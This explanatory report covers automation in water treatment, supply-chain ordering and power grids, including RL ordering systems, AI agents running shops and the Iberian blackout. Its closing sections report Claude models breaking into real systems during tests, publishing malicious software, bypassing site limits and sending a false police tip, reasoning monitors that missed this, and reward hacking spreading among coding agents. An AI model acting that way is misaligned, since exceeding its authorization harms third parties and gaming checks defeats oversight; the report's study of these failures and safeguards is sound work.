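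Even an AI that made every dosing decision correctly might not have prevented this. It would have set the dose to zero when the well was off, but a pump in manual mode would not have responded. Such a controller has to read back the equipment's actual state to check that its commands worked. Staff would also use the manual setting to take control back from an AI, so any fallback that relies on it carries the same hazard. After every test or equipment change, someone has to confirm the position of each switch.

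SCADA already recorded the weight of the acid tank, which could have revealed the fault. The tank lost 140 pounds in 44 hours, or about 3.2 pounds an hour. A fixed rule, with no machine learning, could have raised an alarm whenever the weight fell while the well was off. If the scale could reliably show a loss of 5 pounds, that alarm would have come in under two hours, most of a day before the first complaint. A detector trained on the well's recent history might have struggled, because that history contained no dosing.

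The controller would also need separate steps for clearing an alarm and restarting a pump, so that dealing with a communication fault couldn't start the flow of acid. The surest safeguard, though, is an electrical link between the acid pump and the well pump. Cooper and Wikstrom note that it should be possible to wire the acid pump so that, apart from brief calibration, it runs only when the well pump does. Utah DEQ's *Proposed Amendment to R309-535-5, Fluoridation*, which predates the accident, quotes an existing state requirement that the acid pump's outlet be interconnected with the well pump. At Sandy that link was either missing or ineffective. A working one would have cut power to the acid pump whatever position the switch was in, and whether a person, a PLC or an AI had set the dose.

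## Letting AI order stock and direct shipments

Companies already let software make far more decisions without human approval in supply chains than in grids or water systems. A large retailer's programs can forecast demand, place routine orders, direct warehouse robots and plan delivery routes, while staff handle the exceptions. Much of this is conventional automation that uses forecasts from machine-learning models. At least one company now uses reinforcement learning (RL) to set orders at very large scale, while AI agents have mostly been used in simulations and small shops.

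### Robots and routes

Traffic software in a robotic warehouse typically divides the floor into squares and reserves a few at a time for each robot. If two robots need the same square, one waits or goes around. With 500 robots that each need a new reservation every five seconds, the software makes 100 decisions a second, too many for people to approve. Sensors on each robot stop it when something is in the way, even if the software has reserved the square for it. A bad decision therefore usually causes a delay. For example, four robots might each wait for a square that the next one occupies, until someone backs one of them out.

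Routing software cannot try every route, since a van can visit ten stops in 3.6 million different orders. It searches for a short route that fits the van's capacity, the promised delivery times and the driver's hours. A dispatcher may look over the plan in the morning, but the software can change it as traffic builds up. Errors often come from the data, such as a map that leaves out a low bridge.

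The driver can still refuse to go under the bridge, but that check disappears when software also drives the vehicle. Dai and colleagues cite a recall of Waymo's driverless cars over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. A US regulator disclosed the recall in December 2025.

### How software decides what to order

The reorder point in the earlier warehouse example triggers an order when stock falls to a fixed level. Companies that review stock on a schedule often use an order-up-to rule instead:

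target stock = expected demand over lead time and review period + safety factor × standard deviation of that demand

The software orders the difference between this target and the stock it already has, including goods in transit.

Suppose the warehouse ships an average of 40 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and reviews its stock once a week. Its supplier takes five days to deliver. Today's order, together with the stock on the shelves and on the way, has to last until next week's order arrives in 12 days, so expected demand is 480 cases. Busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation over 12 days is 10 × √12, or about 35 cases. A safety factor of 1.65 gives a 95% chance of not running out and adds 57 cases, which brings the target to 537. With 180 cases on the shelves and 200 on the way, the software orders 157.

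If it ignored the 200 cases in transit, it would order 357. This mistake is easy to make, and AI agents also made it in the trials.

### Why sensible orders cause large swings

Suppose a shop orders every day, forecasts demand from the average of the last five days, and aims to cover two days of demand. One day, customers buy 10 more items than usual. The shop orders 10 extra to replace them. Its average also rises by 2, which raises its two-day target by 4, so it orders 14 extra in all. Five days later, the busy day drops out of the average, and the shop orders 4 fewer than usual.

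The shop has turned one change of 10 into changes of 14 and 4. Measured by variance, its orders vary 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times as much as its customers' demand. Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi published the general result in 2000:

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here p is the number of periods in the moving average and L is the lead time, including the review period. With L = 2 and p = 5, the formula gives 2.12. This version assumes that demand varies randomly around a steady average. The result is a minimum because a shop that also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales adds more variation.

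The shop's orders are its wholesaler's demand, so the swings grow at each stage, which is called the bullwhip effect. The table assumes that every stage uses the same rule and sees only the orders it receives.

| Stage | Variance compared with customers' demand | Standard deviation of daily orders if demand's is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.1 | 15 |
| Wholesaler | 5.1 | 23 |
| Distributor | 13.5 | 37 |
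| Factory | 38 | 61 |

Raising 2.12 to the fourth power gives only about 20. The true figure is higher because each stage's rebound arrives just as the next stage's average is falling. The calculation also allows negative orders, as if stages could return goods freely. A real factory would receive very large orders separated by days with none.

No stage has made a mistake, so checking individual orders wouldn't reveal the problem. Averaging over 20 days instead of five would cut the factory's figure from 38 to about 2.4, but every stage would then take longer to notice a real change in demand. With the five-day average, the figure would be about 9 if every stage could see what customers were buying. Automation can help by shortening L, since software can process orders over the weekend.

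### Reinforcement learning in live ordering

A learned controller can use information that a simple rule ignores, such as an upcoming promotion. In an early attempt at Amazon, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues built a simulator from historical data (*Deep Inventory Management*, 2022). They used it to replay the past with different orders and adjust the controller to improve the result. They report that the controller beat conventional methods and standard reinforcement learning both in simulation and in real deployments.

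Another Amazon team, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, applied the approach to perishable goods and to products with two suppliers. They also built in known properties of good ordering policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assesses the earlier research less favourably, reporting that on standard test problems deep RL matched good conventional rules only after resource-intensive tuning, and that specialised rules often beat it. The survey also describes the evidence before Alibaba's as limited to such tests, but Madeka and colleagues had already reported deployments.

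Alibaba's system provides the best public evidence. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning controller that by October 2025 managed restocking for every product Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping platform. That is more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. If the software reviews each combination weekly, it makes over 140,000 decisions a day. Checking them all at 18 seconds each would take about 700 hours of work a day.

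The controller keeps the form of the order-up-to rule. A neural network chooses the target from recent sales and forecasts, and the software subtracts the stock on hand and in transit. In a test on past data, the same RL method without this structure left products out of stock on 10 percentage points more days and held goods about six days longer. But Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to cancel the structure out. The structure therefore makes absurd orders less likely but doesn't rule them out, so it can't replace a separate cap.

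Alibaba measured the benefit in two main ways:

- In July 2024 it tried the controller on 10% of its imported products and compared them with the other 90%. Stockouts fell by 0.83% and goods spent 9.5 fewer days in stock. But staff had picked products with serious inventory problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway.
- In April 2025 it extended the controller to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, and simulated what the old software would have ordered. Goods spent one day less in stock for imports and two days less for domestic products, with no clear change in stockouts.

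The April result is a more believable guide to what another company might gain, although the domestic improvement is partly due to the simplicity of the method being replaced. Alibaba estimates a saving of 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs on stock worth 5 billion yuan, or about 0.3% of the stock's value. That is worthwhile at Alibaba's size, but a small distributor might not save enough to cover the cost of the specialists.

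Xie and colleagues trained the controller as if delivery times were fixed, and they warn that it may hold too little stock if those times vary a lot. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which may not include the previous year's holiday rush.

### AI agents in the beer game

In Alibaba's system, a network trained for the job sets the target. An AI agent instead uses a general-purpose language model to assess the situation and choose the order itself. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested such agents in the beer game, a simulation that business schools have used for decades. The paper expands a 2025 article by four of the same researchers.

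The game has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players pay for holding stock and for orders they can't fill. Customers buy 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

Long and colleagues gave each position to an AI agent, ran the 25-week game 30 times per model, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students in 12 classes. Older models ran up roughly twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% without special preparation, and Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model than most, cut them by 77%. With spending limits and better information, the best set-up cut costs by 80%.

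The averages hide large differences between identical games:

| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after retraining | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

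GPT-5 mini beat the average student team, but its worst game cost more than that team's. A company runs its supply chain only once, so it can't count on getting the average result.

The agents created much of this variation themselves. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units every week, orders still differed from game to game, and the differences grew over time and towards the factory, an effect they call the agent bullwhip. Asking the model for each decision 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because the model had no stable ordering policy. It overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods in transit. A vendor who offers this kind of voting as a safeguard therefore needs to show that it works.

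The spending cap was simple and effective in this test, but in another test in the paper, a cap reduced the same model's cost by only 3%. The cap was also easier to set than a real one would be, because it limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance. A company that set its cap from last year's sales could block necessary orders during a real surge in demand.

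Retraining worked best when the four positions shared one model that learned from all of them. When each position had its own model, trained on its own costs, the results were worse than with no retraining. This is discouraging for real supply chains, where the stages are usually separate companies that don't share their costs. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, and is easier to arrange than sharing a model.

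All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well be steadier. But the game has only one product, four players and one change in demand, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how a model handles late ships, spoiled food or suppliers that go bankrupt.

### AI agents running real shops

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. According to its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, each slot in the machine fits about 10 products, the inventory fits about 30 of each, and orders should not be "excessively larger than this". This is a request to the model, and the wording itself would not stop an order for 300.

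For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits the required procedures with much of the improvement.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was a poor check. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Since 1958, US law has banned contracts to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, but neither agent objected to one until an employee told them it was illegal.

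Anthropic never gave the shopkeeper access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. The second phase therefore tested an agent whose purchases went through a human. Hostile customers could still exploit the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one of these vending machines went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock.

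Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, then gave agents more authority. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés with no human decision-makers, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing and logistics. The San Francisco shop started with $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It soon placed large unnecessary orders, including for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

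More detail is available on the Stockholm café, which opened in April 2026 and runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and one for 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also reports orders for 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days the agent ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

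Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text it can read at one time. If so, it makes the same mistake as a rule that ignores goods in transit, and keeping an ordinary stock record and subtracting what is already on order would fix it without a better model. The egg order was a different kind of error, because the agent didn't connect it with the kitchen's equipment.

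The café's losses are weaker evidence of how well the agent orders stock. By May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Landymore blames needless supplies, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days and model running costs that matched or exceeded the takings on many days. A café with so few customers would struggle under any manager. A fairer test would compare the agent's waste and shortages with those of a human buyer, or a simple order-up-to rule, at a similar café.

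An AI inventory tool that works in a few shops may not work in thousands. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that Starbucks scrapped such a tool after a full national rollout. A company should check its stock records by hand at a sample of sites before it lets software order stock using those records.

### When a wrong order is dangerous

The 3,000 gloves are a nuisance, but the café can eventually use them. Most ordering errors likewise cost only money, and people have more time to cancel them than they would a wrong command to a valve or generator.

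Medicines, food, fuel and water-treatment chemicals are exceptions because running out can harm people. Suppose a water plant uses 100 kg of disinfectant a day and its supplier takes seven days to deliver. The software should reorder at 1,000 kg, but a faulty stock record causes it to miss the order. If staff notice six days later, when 400 kg is left, the error is already hard to reverse because the plant will run out three days before a new order arrives.

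A wrong delivery can be worse than a missing one. If a driver pumps acid into a tank of hypochlorite, a common disinfectant, the mixture releases chlorine gas. The person receiving the delivery has to check the product and the tank connection, whether a person or an AI placed the order.

Shortages also give buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose five hospitals each need 100 boxes of a drug and the supplier has only 400, so it fills 80% of every order. If each hospital's software responds by ordering 125, each still gets 80 boxes, but the supplier now receives orders for 625 boxes instead of 500. It may then expand production beyond what patients need. During a shortage, any increase in an order should require a person's approval, and the supplier should ration by past use or medical need.

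The goal given to the software also has to suit the product. In one of Alibaba's tests, the training valued a one-point fall in stockouts about the same as holding two fewer days of stock. That trade-off may be reasonable for shampoo, but it would be a poor one for insulin. In the warehouse example, raising the chance of not running out from 95% to 99.9% takes 107 cases of safety stock instead of 57. For a critical product, the extra 50 cases are usually worth keeping.

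### Which orders can go out unreviewed

An AI can place routine orders for known products from approved suppliers without review if a separate program enforces the limits. Dai and colleagues point out that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint, and the shop trials support this. The figures below are starting points that a company should adjust using its own past orders.

| Decision | Can it go out unreviewed? | Limits |
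|---|---|---|
| Restock an ordinary product | Yes | Approved supplier; price within 10% of the last order; caps on quantity and spending |
| Restock fresh food | Yes | No more than the shop can sell before it spoils |
| Restock a medicine, fuel or treatment chemical | Yes, in normal conditions | Same caps, plus a minimum stock with its own alarm |
| Reduce, cancel or substitute an order for a critical product | No | A buyer approves, with advice from a pharmacist or plant operator |
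| Buy a new product or exceed a cap | No | A buyer approves |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | No | A person confirms by calling a number already on file |
| Reroute a delivery van | Yes | Legal driving hours, vehicle height and weight, delivery deadlines |
| Send critical goods to a different site | No | Someone responsible for both sites approves |

A cap on the size of each order isn't enough. The warehouse normally orders about 280 cases a week, so a cap of twice that, 560, would allow the mistaken order for 357. A better limit covers the total of what the warehouse has, has already ordered and is about to order. With a target of 537, that limit might be 600. The correct order brings the total to 537 and passes, while the mistaken one brings it to 737 and goes to a buyer for review.

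Spending caps should also apply to totals. An agent limited to $1,000 per order can still place ten $900 orders with the same supplier, so spending with each supplier needs a weekly cap. Total company spending needs a daily cap too, because software that orders $50 too much of each of 20,000 products wastes $1 million without placing any order that looks unusual.

All of these caps guard against ordering too much, so none would detect the water plant's missing order. To detect it, the plant needs an alarm that uses the scale under the tank rather than the ordering software's stock record. An alarm set at 900 kg would sound with nine days of supply left, giving staff two days to place the order by hand.

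## What goes wrong when decisions outpace human review

In logistics, a buyer can often cancel a bad stock order the next morning. Power grids can leave less time, because automatic devices following their settings can cause a blackout before an operator has finished reading the alarms, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. In Virginia in July 2024, data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid within seconds of each other. AI control caused neither event, but both involved conventional automation and show how fast automatic actions interact, whatever software triggers them.

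### Cascades

In a cascade, each automatic action creates the conditions for the next. Suppose a fault disconnects 355 MW of power plants, and every 100 MW lost causes another 50 MW to disconnect. The losses shrink at each step and add up to 710 MW. If every 100 MW lost causes another 90 MW to disconnect, the total is 3,550 MW. If it causes another 100 MW or more, the losses continue until something stops the cascade or nothing is left to disconnect.

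The Iberian cascade spread through changes in voltage. Besides the power that does useful work, a grid carries reactive power, which shifts back and forth between pieces of equipment. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and heavily loaded lines absorb it. Operators can absorb more by connecting large coils called shunt reactors.

Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 10 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 5 if it cut its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage were already too high. If it disconnects, it absorbs none, and the lines that carried its power produce more reactive power. Both changes raise the voltage, and another plant may then disconnect to protect itself.

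*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that on 28 April 2025 only ten conventional plants in Spain were adjusting continuously to the voltage, fewer than usual. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The last column is a judgement based on those times.

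| Time | What happened | What operators could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two periods of swings, of five and three minutes | Choose between several responses |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants cut about 500 MW and small ones about 208 MW | Connect a reactor, if they noticed at once |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW | Very little in the next 19 seconds |
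| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Nothing by hand |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | Start restoring power |

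Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds. The time between large losses shrank from 19 seconds to about one second, and shrinking gaps like these are a good warning sign of a cascade. But by the time the pattern was visible, it was too late for human approval to help.

Reconnecting reactors was the operators' last realistic chance to stop the voltage rise. Only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors when the earlier swings pulled the voltage down. They had to reconnect each one by hand, and they had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the Granada trip to notice the rise, decide what to do and act.

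There was more time to act earlier in the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, notes that Spain has about 20 GW of hydroelectric plants, many of which can start quickly and help control voltage. Several had shut down that morning because of market prices. EPRI couldn't tell from the public reports whether anyone tried to restart them in the 86 minutes between 11:06 and 12:32.

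Automatic emergency load shedding probably made the Iberian blackout worse. It worked as designed, disconnecting customers when frequency fell. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it pushed the voltage higher and caused further trips, as Bialek explains. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe, according to a passage of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

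Investigators still disagree about which failings mattered most. The panel found no single cause and pointed to manual switching, generators that gave too little voltage support, and weak rules. EPRI puts more weight on the operators' decisions, but the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review. The panel may also have been biased, since its members included an expert from the Spanish grid operator, although experts from unaffected countries led it. The exact order of the final trips is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault recordings and that some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough.

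Part of the remedy is more automation. The panel recommends controlling reactors automatically, making renewable plants respond to voltage, and correcting protection settings so that plants stay connected through brief spikes. A fixed rule could control the reactors, for example by connecting one whenever the voltage stays above 420 kV for five seconds. But plants that stay connected need equipment that can withstand high voltage for longer, and somebody has to pay for it.

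Some cascades are slower. In July 2025, a broken wire took a 400 kV line out of service in the Czech Republic, and generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly. Overloads built up a couple of minutes after the line tripped, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A prepared plan might help in that time, but a new analysis would probably come too late.

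### Many controllers reacting alike

One device disconnecting from the grid is harmless, but if thousands disconnect for the same reason, the grid can suddenly have too little power, as if a large power plant had failed, or too much.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes a fault that began at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Protection equipment correctly disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Automatic switches at both ends then tried to reconnect it three times each, in case the fault had gone. It hadn't, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

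Many nearby data centres used a scheme that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips in one minute, the site switches to backup power and stays on it until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment, and most of it did not return for hours.

The consequences were mild. Frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz, and local voltage peaked at 7% above normal before operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage. But the operators, who plan for the sudden loss of a power plant, had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

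The times in NERC's review suggest a simple fix for this particular fault. If the second round of reconnection attempts had started 45 seconds later, with the same spacing after that, no minute would have contained more than two dips. The line would stay out of service 45 seconds longer whenever the first attempt failed and the second succeeded. Sites that leave the grid after two dips, or that count dips over two minutes, would still leave. NERC advises grid operators to consider this kind of demand loss when they set up automatic reconnection.

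PJM has since reported another loss of about 1,500 MW in the same part of Virginia, in February 2025, and its largest ever, about 3,800 MW, on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a single line out of service and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the total drop PJM measured.) The second wave was 37% the size of the first, so the cascade died out.

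PJM's operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. So people can still manage recovery from an event too fast for them to prevent. Binding rules on which disturbances data centres must ride through are not expected until 2027. Other industries have similar equipment, and NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) examines the same behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

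Software that responds to prices could synchronise much smaller devices. Suppose 100,000 electric cars are plugged in, each with a 7 kW charger, and electricity becomes cheaper at 11 pm. If every charger starts at 11:00:00, demand jumps by 700 MW. On the 30 GW grid in the earlier frequency example, the frequency would fall by about 0.19 Hz per second until power plants and batteries responded. As in the ordering example, nobody would find the fault by inspecting a single charger.

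The simplest remedy is to have each charger wait a random time of up to 30 minutes. Demand then rises by about 23 MW a minute, which a dozen plants like the one in PJM's dispatch example could follow. The chargers don't need to communicate with each other.

The delay costs little. Suppose electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper for four hours each night. A car that needs only three hours of charging can start late at no extra cost. A car that needs all four starts 15 minutes late on average, so its owner buys 1.75 kilowatt-hours at the higher price and pays about 18 cents more. Even if every car needed the full four hours, the total extra cost would be $17,500 a night.

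Random delays don't suit devices meant to help in an emergency, because help that arrives 20 minutes late is useless. Those devices can have different frequency thresholds instead. If the chargers stop at frequencies spread evenly between 49.9 and 49.7 Hz, 350 MW will have stopped by the time the frequency reaches 49.8 Hz. The chargers with the highest thresholds will be interrupted most often, so the operator should rotate the settings.

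A live price can also cause repeated swings. If the price falls, all the chargers start, the extra demand raises the next price, and they all stop again. A minimum running time slows this cycle but doesn't stop it. Assigning each charger a time slot stops it, but requires a central system that can fail. Synchronised devices usually show up as a sharp step in demand or supply at a round time or just after a new price. EPRI says changes to market schedules at the top of the hour have contributed to swings on the Spanish grid before.

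### Acting on stale or false data

Control room operators always work from slightly outdated information about the grid. EPRI notes that the programs that check whether the grid could survive another fault typically run every 5 to 15 minutes. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on the link to France. They averaged one action every 25 seconds, or about 12 between checks if the program runs every five minutes. An AI that acted once a second would take 300 actions between those checks.

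Any of those actions could put the grid in a state that no program has checked. The remedy is to rerun the check after each important action and limit the controller to as many changes as the check can keep up with. This gives up some of the speed that made the controller attractive, and may be too slow in an emergency.

Current data can also be wrong. At Taum Sauk, the pump controls and the operator both relied on the false water level. In Brazil in 2023, the control room model did not accurately represent how wind and solar equipment behaves, according to EPRI. Operators didn't know they were running the grid at risk, and about 30 million people lost power after one line tripped.

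Rooftop solar creates a similar problem for load shedding. Suppose a neighbourhood uses 10 MW and its roofs produce 12 MW. An emergency scheme designed before solar panels were common disconnects the neighbourhood to reduce demand, but the grid loses 2 MW of supply when it is already short. The Iberian panel suggests blocking the disconnection when power is flowing out of an area. That requires a measurement at each local line, and many operators have poor information at that level. After a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner had to go door to door to collect records from thousands of solar inverters.

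This kind of failure is often visible when equipment does not respond as predicted. If a controller connects a reactor and expects the voltage to fall by 5 kV, but it falls by only 1 kV, the controller should stop and hand over to its fallback. The threshold for stopping is hard to choose because predictions are worst in emergencies, when handing over is also most disruptive.

### Pursuing the wrong objective

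A controller can do exactly what it was asked and still cause harm if its goal leaves something out. The Virginia data centres' settings protected their computers well but did not account for the grid.

Spain's operators also had a narrow goal when they acted to stop the swings. The panel says their measures succeeded. EPRI is less convinced, because it found that the grid was barely damping that morning's swings, and it says the measures treated the symptoms. Whether or not the measures worked, they reduced the voltage margin, which the operators' immediate goal did not cover.

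Official scores can also be misleading. According to gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report on the blackout, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The European method for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had none. An AI rewarded for avoiding official violations would have received a perfect score on the day of the blackout.

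Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because training searches for whatever raises the reward, as when controllers in the grid competition earned more reward by switching off healthy lines. The typical sign is a score that keeps improving while complaints, wear or some other measure outside the reward gets worse. Staff therefore need to track a few outcomes that the controller isn't trained on, and should expect some of these to conflict with the savings the vendor promised.

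### Safety margins worn away unnoticed

The margin between a grid's voltage limit and the voltage at which plants may disconnect gives people time to act. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, while some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV and others up to 440, so the margin was 5 kV at most. On the morning of the blackout, the voltage at one stage changed by roughly 45 kV in five minutes, or 9 kV a minute. At that rate, a 5 kV margin lasts 33 seconds. Most of Europe keeps to 420 kV, which would leave 20 kV below the higher threshold, or a little over two minutes. That is still short, but it might be enough to connect a reactor.

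The grid had already lost some of its safety margin before it was needed. The panel found that protection at some plants was set to trip at a lower voltage than required. pv magazine reports that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A generator had also become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. EPRI says the number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025.

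These problems may not look alarming from day to day. EPRI raises the possibility of "normalization of deviance", in which staff stop reacting when a limit is broken because nothing bad happened the last time. Earlier that morning, high voltage had disconnected some large customers, and EPRI says the operators still didn't move the grid to a more cautious state.

An AI that saves money can erode margins in the same way, and much faster. The tank scheduler in the pumping example would have done so if it had no hard minimum. A controller that runs a line at 98% of its limit every afternoon may go a year without an alarm. Operators can check for this by recording the smallest margin each day and plotting it over several months. If savings rise as the margin falls, the AI may simply be using up the reserve. A hard limit prevents that, but the operator must then keep paying for plants or stored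 water it seldom uses.

### AI agents acting on real systems

Unlike relays and PLCs, AI agents can judge whether their surroundings are real, and in 2026 some of them got it wrong. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

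In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from points partway through and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence, but that pursuing the task had biased its interpretation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to keep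 working on the task even when that could cause harm.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. None of the original prompts had stated which systems were in scope, so clearer instructions might have helped in that case.

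In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models' outputs described the scenario as a simulation, correctly this time.

Supervising an agent by reading its explanations can fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

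Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything and more safeguards are active. It also found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. But in October it disclosed milder incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

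### Cheating that spreads among agents

An agent may also learn bad habits from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so an agent that did this was cheating. It could instead report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

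Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of accepted submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Further tests traced this initial increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so teamwork had little to do with the increase.

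From the second round on, each agent could also see in the record what code its teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted, so it could copy them. Vaid reports causal evidence that cheating spreads from agent to agent and also arises independently.

A plant operator could make the same mistake when instructing a maintenance agent. If the operator tells the agent that a job is accepted once the alarm clears, the agent may find that changing the alarm threshold is quicker than repairing the pump. Separating the agents' records would limit how much they copy this shortcut, but it would also stop them from learning from each other's good solutions. A better safeguard would be to have a person or a separate program check the pump itself, although this takes longer than checking the alarm.

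### What carries over to infrastructure

The confusion between tests and reality carries over most directly to infrastructure. An agent running on a digital twin or in shadow mode may see much the same screen as in live operation. If someone tells it that it is in a simulation but mistakenly connects it to live controls, the plant has repeated Anthropic's error on physical equipment. The test connection itself has to block commands to equipment, whatever the agent believes.

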